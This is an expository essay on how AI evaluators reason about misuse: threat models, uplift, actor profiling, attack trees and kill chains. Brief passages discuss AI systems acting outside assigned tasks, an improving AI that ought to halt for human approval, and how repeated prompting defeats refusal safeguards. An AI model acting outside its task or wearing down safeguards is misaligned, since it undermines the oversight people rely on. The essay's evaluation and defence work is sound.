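# Security reasoning about dangerous capabilities and misuse in AI evaluation

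## Security reasoning and its use in AI evaluation

AI evaluators test what new models can do, and some of these tests concern misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Most of the models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Someone might use one to break into a computer network or to help plan an attack with a chemical weapon. Evaluators cannot wait for such an event to learn whether a model is dangerous, and they cannot stage one, so much of their work is reasoning about things that have not happened. They borrow that reasoning from two older fields. Computer security offers ways to think about an intelligent opponent, and risk analysis offers ways to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be.

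### The security mindset

The security mindset is the habit of looking for ways somebody could make a product do harm, whereas most people want to know whether it works. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) illustrated it in *The Security Mindset* with the ant farms that Uncle Milton Industries sold to children. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address, and the company then posted the ants. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a stranger wrote down.

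The friend saw how the service worked, while Schneier saw that nobody checked whether the person who filled in the card lived at the address on it. Another of his examples comes from a student in a security course at the University of Washington, who collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name. This is convenient for honest customers, but a thief who knew the surname of anyone whose car was in the workshop could take that car the same way. Whether the dealership should tighten its checks depends on its liability and insurance, which Schneier treats as specialist knowledge that people can pick up later. He thinks it is much harder to teach people to notice such weaknesses.

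In comments on the essay, several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One gave the example of a designer who chooses a bolt that will snap before the expensive casting around it does. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, gave a reply that seems right. He said engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. Cahalan also thought that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, which is worth remembering when applying the security mindset.

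### Accidents and opponents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this difference with numbers in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input per session, or roughly 8,000 bits, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, and a billion inputs arrive every second. If the inputs are unrelated to the flaw, about one in 10²³⁰⁰ will trigger it, and the average wait is around 10²²⁹¹ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Random testing will never reveal the flaw, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to work out one of the bad inputs. A record of safe operation in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about what happens under attack.

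Extra barriers also work differently against an attacker, who looks for a weakness they share and tries another way in when one is closed. If seven independent parts each fail one time in ten, all seven fail together one time in ten million, and an engineer concerned only with accidents can rely on that figure. A character in MIRI's dialogue tries to apply the same idea to a password file by encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else. Her companion asks why she doesn't encrypt the key too, or hide seven keys in different places. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't work here, because an attacker who can read the first two keys from the disk can probably read the other five the same way.

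Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia". He thinks it is necessary and that many programmers can do it. The second half of the security mindset, which he considers much rarer, is to distrust one's own assumptions and design systems that need fewer of them. In the password case, this means storing only a one-way hash of each password, so that an attacker who reads the whole file still has no password to enter. The hash is a scrambled version that can confirm a correct password but cannot practically be turned back into one.

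The same attitude extends to flaws that look harmless. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes companies that sent email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, and assumed that replies went nowhere. Then a man registered the domain and began receiving other people's bank statements and information about military sites in Iraq. A clever enough designer might have foreseen this, but refusing to depend on the assumption would have avoided the problem without such foresight.

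### Threat model, dangerous capability, uplift and marginal risk

Most of the reasoning about misuse relies on four terms. Bicycle theft outside a railway station can illustrate all of them, as a stand-in for a more serious harm.

A *threat model* is a structured account of who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. Attack trees and kill chains are among the standard ways to set out such steps. Here the actor is a thief with little skill and a few minutes to spare, who must choose a bicycle, defeat the lock, ride away and sell it. Defeating the lock is the bottleneck, the step that stops most thieves of this type.

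Now suppose a manufacturer releases a cheap cordless tool that cuts through hardened steel in under a minute. Nearly everyone who buys it will use it on pipes and fence posts, but its cutting power is still a *dangerous capability*, meaning an ability that materially weakens a bottleneck in a credible pathway to serious harm. A brighter torch would also help the thief somewhat, but it does not qualify because darkness was not stopping him.

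*Uplift* is how much a tool improves an actor's chance, speed or scale of success. If thieves steal 10 bicycles in 100 attempts with hand tools and 60 with the new cutter, the uplift is 50 bicycles per 100 attempts. *Marginal risk* is the risk the product adds to what actors could already do with other available tools. If thieves can already steal 55 bicycles in 100 attempts with a rival cutter, the new one adds only 5. Both figures are correct, but the manufacturer will want to quote the 5 and the cyclists' association the 50.

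Two complications carry over to AI. First, if the new cutter costs a tenth as much as its rival, people who never stole bicycles may start, so the marginal risk can be large even if each attempt is barely more likely to succeed. Second, the baseline can move. If each year's cutter raises the previous year's figure by 5, no single release looks important, but after ten years almost no lock is worth buying.

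### Why a general-purpose model is harder to analyse

The dealership in Schneier's essay has one thing to protect, at one counter, so an analyst could quickly list the ways to steal a car from it. An AI model gives the analyst no single asset or place to start from. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a good account of the difficulties. A foundation model learns from broad data and can serve many purposes, and it is "dual-use" if it could also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten public safety. NIST observes that people apply such models in fields, and build them into products, that the developer never considered. Since the developer cannot foresee every use, it cannot list every misuse in advance.

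The users vary just as much. NIST gives the example of a model that can find software vulnerabilities automatically. A criminal organisation and a government would use that ability differently, so it needs at least two separate analyses. Ten worrying capabilities, five types of actor and twenty kinds of target make a thousand combinations. Most will be implausible or trivial, so someone has to decide which few justify an expensive test.

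Evaluators of AI misuse also have no fixed target to consider. A bank's security team defends the bank and knows what attackers want, whereas a model is usually the tool in an attack on a third party, whose defences the developer neither controls nor knows much about. For this reason, NIST stresses that misuse risk depends on the motives and resources of the people involved and on society's defences, as well as on the model. Many harms require a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few. Attackers may already have tools that suit them better, and controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model can explain.

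Evaluators can therefore underestimate or overestimate risk. They may miss a use that nobody thought of, or they may find an impressive ability and overlook the later steps at which the plan would have failed. Forecasting does not help much. More data and computing power tend to improve models in general, but NIST regards them as imprecise guides to the particular abilities that matter for misuse.

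### How the reasoning entered AI evaluation

Developers adopted security reasoning in their safety frameworks, which describe dangerous capabilities and set capability thresholds. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a company says it will apply stronger protections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, are early examples of such frameworks. Governments set up institutes to do similar work from outside the companies, and NIST reports that the British and American institutes have worked together.

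The U.S. AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, wrote draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, which turns security concepts into a procedure. The draft says that before training a model, a developer should draw up what NIST calls threat profiles, which correspond closely to threat models. Each profile names the actors who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model's abilities are relevant to each task, and the harm that would result. The developer then estimates the likelihood and size of the harm in each profile, taking into account the number of potential attackers and the alternatives they already have. The developer later tests the model, using the profiles to decide what to cover. The guidance covers only the marginal risk from deliberate misuse.

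The institute published a first draft in July 2024. After more than 70 experts commented, it published a second draft on 15 January 2025, with new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the notice accompanying the second draft, says the institute further clarified the importance of marginal risk. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025.

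No final version seems to have appeared. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no step after comments closed in March 2025, although NIST has since issued later numbers in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4. The institute has changed its name twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The newer name appears in NIST's *Super intelligence*, a page that reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026 on terminology. NIST's guidelines are voluntary, so the second draft is best read as a clear statement of method with no legal force.

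### The dispute over whether the security mindset suits AI

Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue on computer security was also about alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims their makers intend. He thought that people who work on alignment need the rarer half of the security mindset. He recalls a conversation about an AI system that might improve itself overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought this unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it should not be anyone's job to guess how fast the system will improve, because the system should measure its own improvement and stop beyond a set amount until a programmer has approved what it has done. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he adds that the builders of a very new kind of system have to invent their own defences, because they cannot look up established ones as the builders of a simple system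 can.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, rejected the comparison with computer security. He argued partly that machine learning is a strange field to which intuitions formed elsewhere do not transfer. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol will usually produce nonsense or a security hole. His stronger argument is that training has no opponent that adapts to it. A computer defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and find ways around it, whereas a training method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time will keep doing so. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, and nothing in that procedure works to defeat the method.

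The usual reply accepts that the training procedure is not an adversary but holds that it may produce a system that is one, so whoever chooses the training objective and the data needs to consider what sort of system will result. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but denied that the mere possibility of one makes present alignment research a contest with an opponent. The two sides disagree about how many of the plausible ways of training an AI system would produce a hostile one, which is an empirical question that the analogy with security cannot answer. NIST has begun to prepare for cases that fit neither view neatly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans separate principles for incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their assigned task during training or evaluation.

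Security reasoning applies much more easily to misuse, because the adversary is a person. Pope acknowledges that some users of a released model will work on their inputs until the model misbehaves. His example is ChatGPT, which stayed within bounds in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever prompter. If a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests, to use Pope's figure, and a person makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who learns from each refusal, or from other people's successes, should do better. In early 2025, NIST described safeguards as often brittle.

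Yudkowsky's advice about assumptions also applies to AI. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous questions is relying on the refusals to hold. Removing the most dangerous material from the training data, one of the measures NIST lists, is meant to keep the answer unavailable even when a refusal fails. This is similar to the hashed password but less secure, since a model may work out or look up what its developer left out.

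Part of Pope's objection holds even for misuse. Although an attacker adapts, a chemical reaction fails for ordinary physical reasons, so the engineer's arithmetic of random failure is right for steps of that kind. The security mindset can also lead to more protection than the expected losses justify. A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* asked whether large companies are really making a mistake when they forgo elaborate precautions against fraud, if the losses are only a tiny fraction of their yearly costs. Tolerating some fraud is sensible when each loss is small and the total is fairly steady, but the same tolerance would be reckless where a single success could kill thousands of people. To tell which situation a threat resembles, an evaluator needs estimates of likelihood and impact, which the security mindset does not supply. Schneier's essay, for example, identifies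 a real gap in the ant-farm business but does not mention anyone who had received ants from an enemy.

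## Describing who might misuse a model

Any estimate of likelihood or impact has to begin with a particular person or group, because the same model ability can matter far more to one user than to another. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. An experienced researcher who could do as well unaided would save time but gain little else. A beginner would gain knowledge but might have no laboratory to use it in, and a state weapons programme already employs people who know the answers. The test score is the same in all three cases, so an evaluator can't tell from it alone how much closer anyone has come to causing harm.

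Carter Musheno uses ladders and gates to describe potential misuse in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 post from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials and access the actor needs to reach it. Every actor starts with some rungs, and a model can add only some of the others. It may explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it cannot supply centrifuges.

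The choice of actor also affects how evaluators should run a test. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of its attempts, evaluators have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one success in 5 attempts and about an 87% chance in 100. The 10% figure suits an actor with one evening and a small budget, while the 87% figure suits one who is patient and well funded. The second actor also needs enough knowledge to pick out the two or so good answers among a hundred.

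In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's paper from Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) claims that nobody can reliably interpret a test result without knowing which actor the evaluators had in mind. Zhang also claims that results from different laboratories are comparable only if the laboratories describe actors in the same terms. If two companies each measure how much their model helps a "novice", but one recruits biology students and the other recruits accountants, they are measuring from different starting points.

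If a model fails a task completely even when experts with a generous budget use it, nearly all weaker actors will probably fail with it too. But such clear failures are becoming harder to obtain. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

### Six attributes of an actor

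Zhang describes an actor by six attributes, drawn from earlier work on terrorism, biological weapons and computer security. Each has four or five tiers.

| Attribute | What it covers | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill with AI systems | Uses existing interfaces; runs own models; builds systems around models; alters models directly; extends what the field thinks possible |
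| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, apart from anything AI provides | None; knows concepts and can follow instructions; can plan an approach; works and solves problems independently; has mastery and innovates |
| Organisational capacity | The people involved and how they work together | One person or a small cluster; informal group; group with defined roles; organisation with central command; lasting institution |
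| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; own purpose-built facilities; large-scale facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; above that |
| Time horizon | Time spent on the aim, including preparation | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

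Some of these attributes are easy to confuse. Technical sophistication refers to skill with AI, while domain knowledge refers to knowledge of the weapon or the target, so an excellent machine-learning engineer may know no microbiology. Infrastructure covers what actors already control, and financial capacity covers what they could still buy. For example, a university researcher may have access to an expensive laboratory but have almost no money.

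Zhang based the boundaries for money and time partly on past cases. Oftedal's 2015 analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe found that nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. A test that assumes a small budget therefore fits most terrorists on record but leaves out some of the most ambitious.

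The evidence on time is weaker. In 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about one in five plots took ten days or less to plan, while roughly a quarter took more than nine months. For cyber attacks, Zhang uses the security company Mandiant's finding that intruders in 2025 typically spent 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. This figure leaves out preparation before the break-in, so the two sets of figures measure different things, as Zhang acknowledges.

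Two invented profiles show how the attributes affect a test. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory but very little money, and has pursued the plan for months. This person already knows most of the relevant science, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning, and recruiting participants with doctoral training. The other is a group of five criminals with moderate funds, some skill with AI, little knowledge of their target and about a week to spend. For this group, evaluators should test whether a model fills gaps in knowledge quickly enough to be useful. An evaluator who described both as "moderately capable" would probably use the same test for both.

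The profiles also show that people could easily apply the tiers differently. Zhang writes that the researcher has minimal experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but assigns the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but Zhang places them in the tier for actors who own and control theirs. The quality checks did not include having several evaluators profile the same actor independently, and the taxonomy needs such a trial before anyone relies on it for comparisons. The taxonomy also allows 12,500 combinations, so evaluators still have to decide which few to test.

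### RAND's five tiers of operational capacity

The best-known alternative reduces all these factors to a single scale. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on preventing the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The scale has five tiers of operational capacity (OC), numbered 1 to 5, each defined by an upper limit on the attackers' resources.

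| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal equipment |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
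| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

The tiers describe operations, so the same government can mount an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. RAND thinks the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. The budgets can also be misleading, because a state that has already developed its tools pays much less for the next attack than a newcomer would.

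RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies a complicated reality. OC3, for example, includes both an employee with a grudge, who may have little money and no accomplices but can already reach sensitive systems, and a criminal gang with ample money and no access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. This suits a defender choosing how much protection to buy, since each tier includes the capacities of those below it and a system built to resist OC4 should also resist most weaker attackers. The scale is less useful for someone designing a misuse test, who needs to know which particular thing the actor lacks.

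A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same tier definitions to the theft of research ideas. Experts consulted for the report judged several attack methods feasible even at OC1, mainly because those methods rely on human and organisational failures by the defender. A weak attacker may therefore get further than expected for its tier if the target is careless.

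### How developers describe the actor

The safety policies of twelve developers, which Zhang examined as they stood on 21 April 2026, vary widely in the phrases they use to describe who might misuse a model for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Magic, a developer of coding models, gives the most specific description. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer-science undergraduate. With three months and $1 million of computing power, this actor has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could build a test around this description because it specifies the actor's ability, time and budget. However, it doesn't specify whether the actor works alone or has any access to the target, and "substantial chance" could mean 10% or 60%.

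Other policies rely on labels. Google DeepMind's policy mentions "well-resourced state actors", and Meta's refers to a well-resourced group of highly skilled people. Neither phrase specifies how much money or time the actors have, and a group could seem well resourced with $1 million or $1 billion. Labels for weak actors are no clearer. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic's policy gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, while G42's describes a person with only introductory experience of biology. Amazon's policy uses "a non-subject matter expert", which covers both a school pupil and a professor of physics.

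Some policies do not describe an actor at all. Zhang found no description of actors for either weapons or cyber attacks in the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, and Anthropic's describes actors for weapons but not for cyber attacks. Several major developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have largely not described who might misuse their models. Zhang cites DeepSeek and MiniMax as examples. This gap is unfortunate because a developer that has released a model's weights cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

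The vagueness matters because several developers promise realistic tests. Microsoft, for instance, says the resources evaluators put into drawing out a model's abilities should reflect those available to the actors. Outsiders can't check whether it has done so without knowing who the actors are. The company's evaluators may still have specific actors in mind, since they may use detailed profiles that they don't publish.

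Some of this wording may since have changed. At the time of the survey, Anthropic's and Meta's policies were less than three weeks old, and Google DeepMind's was already in its third version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific between versions. The median score was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" in its thresholds without saying how to measure them. Describing the actor vaguely makes such a threshold even less precise. This vagueness also matters legally in California, where a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its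 own policy.

### Many novices and a few experts

An estimate of risk depends on how many people are able to do harm and whether any of them want to. Even a complete profile using Zhang's attributes omits both, because the attributes describe only what actors can do. RAND's ratings of attack methods have a similar limit, since they give the chance that a single operation succeeds, regardless of how many groups try.

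The number of attempts each group makes matters a lot. Suppose experts make 10 attempts a year at some harm and novices make 10,000, and a new model then improves everyone's chances of success.

| | Attempts a year | Success rate before | Expected successes before | Success rate after | Expected successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 30% | 3 | 33% | 3.3 |
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.1% | 10 |
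| Total | 10,010 | | 4 | | 13.3 |

The model raises each expert's chance of success by 3 percentage points and each novice's by less than a tenth of a point. Yet novices account for 9 of the 9.3 additional successes, and their share of all successes rises from a quarter to three quarters. Novices using the model still fail 999 times in 1,000, so an evaluator who watched 100 of them would most likely see every one fail, and might conclude that the model gave them no dangerous help.

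This result assumes 10,000 real attempts. If 10,000 people are curious about the harm, but only 100 intend to cause it and persist long enough to make a serious attempt, the expected number of novice successes rises only from 0.01 to 0.1. The total rises from 3.01 to 3.4, and experts account for nearly all of those successes. At these success rates, novices contribute more of the increase than experts only if they make more than about 333 serious attempts a year. They account for more than half of all successes after the model's release only if they make more than 3,300.

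Such numbers are plausible for hacking, since an attacker can try the same method on thousands of targets with little effort, but they look much too high for terrorism. The American dataset that Zhang used contains 1,360 cases of terrorism of every kind from 1980 to 2016, or fewer than 40 a year. Most were far simpler than building a biological weapon. The dataset covers only one country and presumably misses undiscovered plots, but the gap is still large.

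An evaluator shouldn't treat the number of serious attempts as fixed, because a model could raise it as well as the success rate. Many people who would like to cause harm probably give up at an early setback, and a model that explains what went wrong may keep some of them going. Dividing attackers into novices and experts is also crude, since skill has been a poor guide to risk in recorded misuse. A full estimate would have to include how much harm each success does.

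### Which actors matter most in biological risk

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) studied a more general version of this problem, asking whether the greater biological threat comes from the many people with few resources or the few with a great deal of power. In their model, an actor has to complete a series of independent steps before a biological release can happen.

*Who Should We Fear More* assumes that an actor's chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for the weakest actors, rising steeply in the middle and levelling off near certainty for the strongest. It also assumes that power follows a power law, so very powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones. Under these assumptions, if a biological event occurred, a powerful actor would still probably be behind it. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the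 more likely source.

An actor has to succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance of completing any step and 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance. With six steps, the strong actors can expect 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3 successes, and the weak ones 10,000 × 0.1⁶, or 0.01. With three steps, they can expect about 7.3 and 10. Halving the number of steps makes each weak actor a thousand times more likely to succeed, but each strong actor only about 1.4 times more likely, because strong actors would probably have completed the extra steps anyway.

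The earlier example of novices and experts fits this pattern. The model's effect there is the same as removing a single step that only 10% of novices would have completed, compared with about 91% of experts. To find out whether a model shifts the danger towards weaker actors, an evaluator should therefore look for steps that the model could complete for them.

Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion is about who would probably be responsible if an event happened, and it depends on assumptions about power and difficulty that are hard to check. In the six-step case, raising the weak actors' chance of success at each step from 10% to 30% would give them 7.3 expected successes, more than the strong actors' 5.3. Sandberg and Nelson also measure power on a single scale, like RAND's, which makes it hard to represent Zhang's graduate researcher, who knows a lot but has little money.

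Steps also differ in difficulty, and the hardest one matters most in determining who can succeed. If a weak actor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of obtaining some essential material, that actor's overall chance is at most one in a thousand, even if a model makes every other step certain.

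## Tracing the steps from a model to a harm

An evaluator has to write down all the steps to a harm before finding the hardest one. A *pathway* is the series of steps that leads from an actor's intention to a harm. Evaluators usually study pathways through *threat scenarios*, which are specific cases with a named type of actor, a target, a series of steps and an outcome. The observation that a model is good at conversation can be developed into a scenario by specifying who would use that ability and for what, as in "Five criminals use the model to run investment scams on thousands of pensioners at once." An analyst can then ask what the criminals would have to do next.

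### Finding scenarios

One way to find scenarios is to work backwards from the harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's current policy on catastrophic risks, starts with a list of outcomes to prevent. Meta then works out which chains of events could produce each outcome and which abilities a model would need to contribute, and bases its model tests on this analysis. For example, one outcome is large-scale financial loss through long-running scams. In the scenario behind it, a scam operation automates most of its work, from choosing victims to moving the money. One ability this requires is running tens of thousands of realistic online accounts with little human help. Meta prefers to start with outcomes because they change more slowly than models' abilities.

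Working backwards keeps attention on severe harms, but it can't find a harm that nobody put on the list. Meta's criteria also keep the list short. An outcome must be catastrophic and out of reach for people using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and Meta must be able to simulate at least one scenario that leads to it. These criteria can exclude damage that builds up slowly or that nobody knows how to simulate. Meta handles some of these harms through other processes and acknowledges it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

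Analysts can also work forwards, starting with something a model has newly become able to do and asking who would want to misuse it. If a model can imitate a voice from a short recording, they might consider fake calls from relatives, false instructions to a bank clerk, or an attempt to get past a telephone identity check. This can reveal uses that nobody would have found by starting from a list of catastrophes, but most of the ideas will be minor or will fail at a later step. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, cautioned in a brief on thresholds that looking at capabilities alone may miss how people could use a system after its release. In a later report on risk taxonomy, the Forum observed that effective threat modelling usually combines both directions.

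Studying past cases requires less guesswork. For cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests looking at disasters such as NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, and the Morris Worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. An analyst can see what the attackers did, how long it took and where they nearly failed. However, the record leaves out attacks that nobody detected and attacks that people considered but abandoned because one step was too hard. Leaving out the abandoned attacks is a serious problem because a capable model might make them feasible.

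Expert panels can fill part of this gap. Specialists often know which step usually goes wrong, even if nobody has written it down. Meta holds workshops with its own and outside experts, and for certain risks it includes government officials because they have knowledge that others lack. Developers also use surveys and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out an incident. The Belfer Center has used pre-mortems, in which participants assume that the harm has already happened and explain how. The main weakness of panels is that their members tend to share a background. People who have worked in a laboratory for twenty years may have forgotten what stops a beginner, and a panel of virologists is unlikely to think of a new kind of bank fraud.

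These methods fail in different ways, so an evaluator should use several. Even then, the evaluator will miss some pathways, and few developers have promised to look for them. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve developers they assessed scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The developers' policies mostly start from fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. However, the scores measure written commitments, and some developers may do more than they promise.

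### Attack trees

An attacker usually has several ways to reach the same goal, and an attack tree is a diagram that sets them out. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. Below it are four ways to reach it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Each of these becomes a smaller goal with its own branches. To learn the combination, for example, an attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner.

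Most branches in the tree are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, but some steps require every branch below them. For example, eavesdropping on the owner works only if the attacker can both listen to the conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

The analyst gives each of the lowest branches a value and works upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", a goal with alternative branches is possible when at least one of them is, and a goal with several required branches is possible only when all of them are. In Schneier's illustration, two attacks are possible, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. If the values are costs, the analyst takes the cheapest of the alternative branches and adds up the required ones.

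Suppose an attacker can reach a goal by route A, which costs 100, or by route B, which requires two steps costing 30 and 50. Route B costs 80 in total, so the attacker chooses it. The table shows what happens when a new AI model makes different parts of the tree cheaper.

| | Route A | Route B | Route chosen | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 100 | 30 + 50 = 80 | B | 80 |
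| Model cuts A to 90 | 90 | 30 + 50 = 80 | B | 80 |
| Model cuts A to 70 | 70 | 30 + 50 = 80 | A | 70 |
| Model cuts B's second step to 10 | 100 | 30 + 10 = 40 | B | 40 |

If the cost of route A falls from 100 to 90, an evaluator who tests only that route will correctly report a 10% saving, but the attacker gains nothing because route B costs 80. The attacker benefits only if A's cost falls below 80, so even a saving of 30 on A lowers the attacker's cost by only 10. On route B, every unit saved lowers the attacker's cost by one unit, so cutting the second step from 50 to 10 halves the total. It also puts the goal within reach of new people, such as someone with a budget of 60, who could afford neither route before.

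The answer depends on who the attacker is. If route B requires bribing an employee and the attacker doesn't know any, only route A is available, and a cut from 100 to 90 is a real saving. Schneier stresses that analysts must combine the tree with knowledge of the attacker. Organised criminals may accept a risk of prison and terrorists may accept death, whereas bored graduate students studying a system usually won't try bribery or blackmail. An evaluator should therefore work through the tree separately for each type of attacker.

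The tree also shows how much a defence achieves. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the safe's owner pays the person who knows the combination more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the attacker's cost rises only to $60,000 because, Schneier presumes, the attacker would hire thugs to threaten that person instead. Similarly, an AI developer that blocks help with one branch can't make the attack any harder than the easiest remaining branch.

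Schneier found that the parts of a system people worry about are usually not the weak ones. Users of PGP, a program that encrypts email, debated whether to use longer encryption keys. His attack tree for PGP suggested that key length hardly mattered, because an attacker could much more easily record what the victim typed or tamper with the program on the victim's computer. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that a model is excellent at a difficult task should check whether an attacker would need to do that task.

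The cost rule assumes that attackers know every branch, which is often false. An attacker who has thought only of route A will pay 100, so a model that merely mentions route B saves that person 20 without making any step cheaper. The analyst may also miss branches. Schneier recommends giving the tree to other people to extend, perhaps over several months, and admits that everyone may still miss an attack. A missing alternative can make the attack look more expensive than it is, while a missing required step can make it look cheaper. Costs also leave out the chance that a step fails, but analysts can add probabilities to the steps.

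### The kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK

Cyber security analysts can usually start from an existing model of how attacks unfold. In 2011, the American defence company Lockheed Martin described a seven-stage "kill chain" for computer intrusions, borrowing the term from the military. In *reconnaissance*, the attackers study the target, and in *weaponisation* they prepare the malicious software. *Delivery* gets the software to the target, *exploitation* uses a weakness to make it run, and *installation* gives the attackers lasting access. In *command and control*, they direct the software remotely, and in *actions on objectives* they carry out their goal, such as stealing or destroying data. In this model, the attackers need all seven stages, so a defender can stop the attack by stopping any one of them.

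ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers similar material in much more detail. It is a matrix of *tactics*, the attackers' intermediate goals, and *techniques*, the methods they use to reach those goals. For example, gaining initial access to a network is a tactic, and sending a deceptive attachment to a chosen person is one technique for doing so. In an attack tree, tactics are the smaller goals and techniques are the alternative branches below them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often use both the kill chain and ATT&CK when they consider how a model could assist an attack.

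Both are useful checklists that give developers and defenders a common vocabulary, but they are limited because they record past behaviour. MITRE builds ATT&CK from observed attacks, and the kill chain describes how intrusions have typically unfolded. Attackers chose those methods based on what each option cost at the time. In the earlier example, years of records would show attackers using route B and never route A. If a new model cut the cost of A from 100 to 20, the records would describe B in great detail but might not mention A, which attackers were about to adopt.

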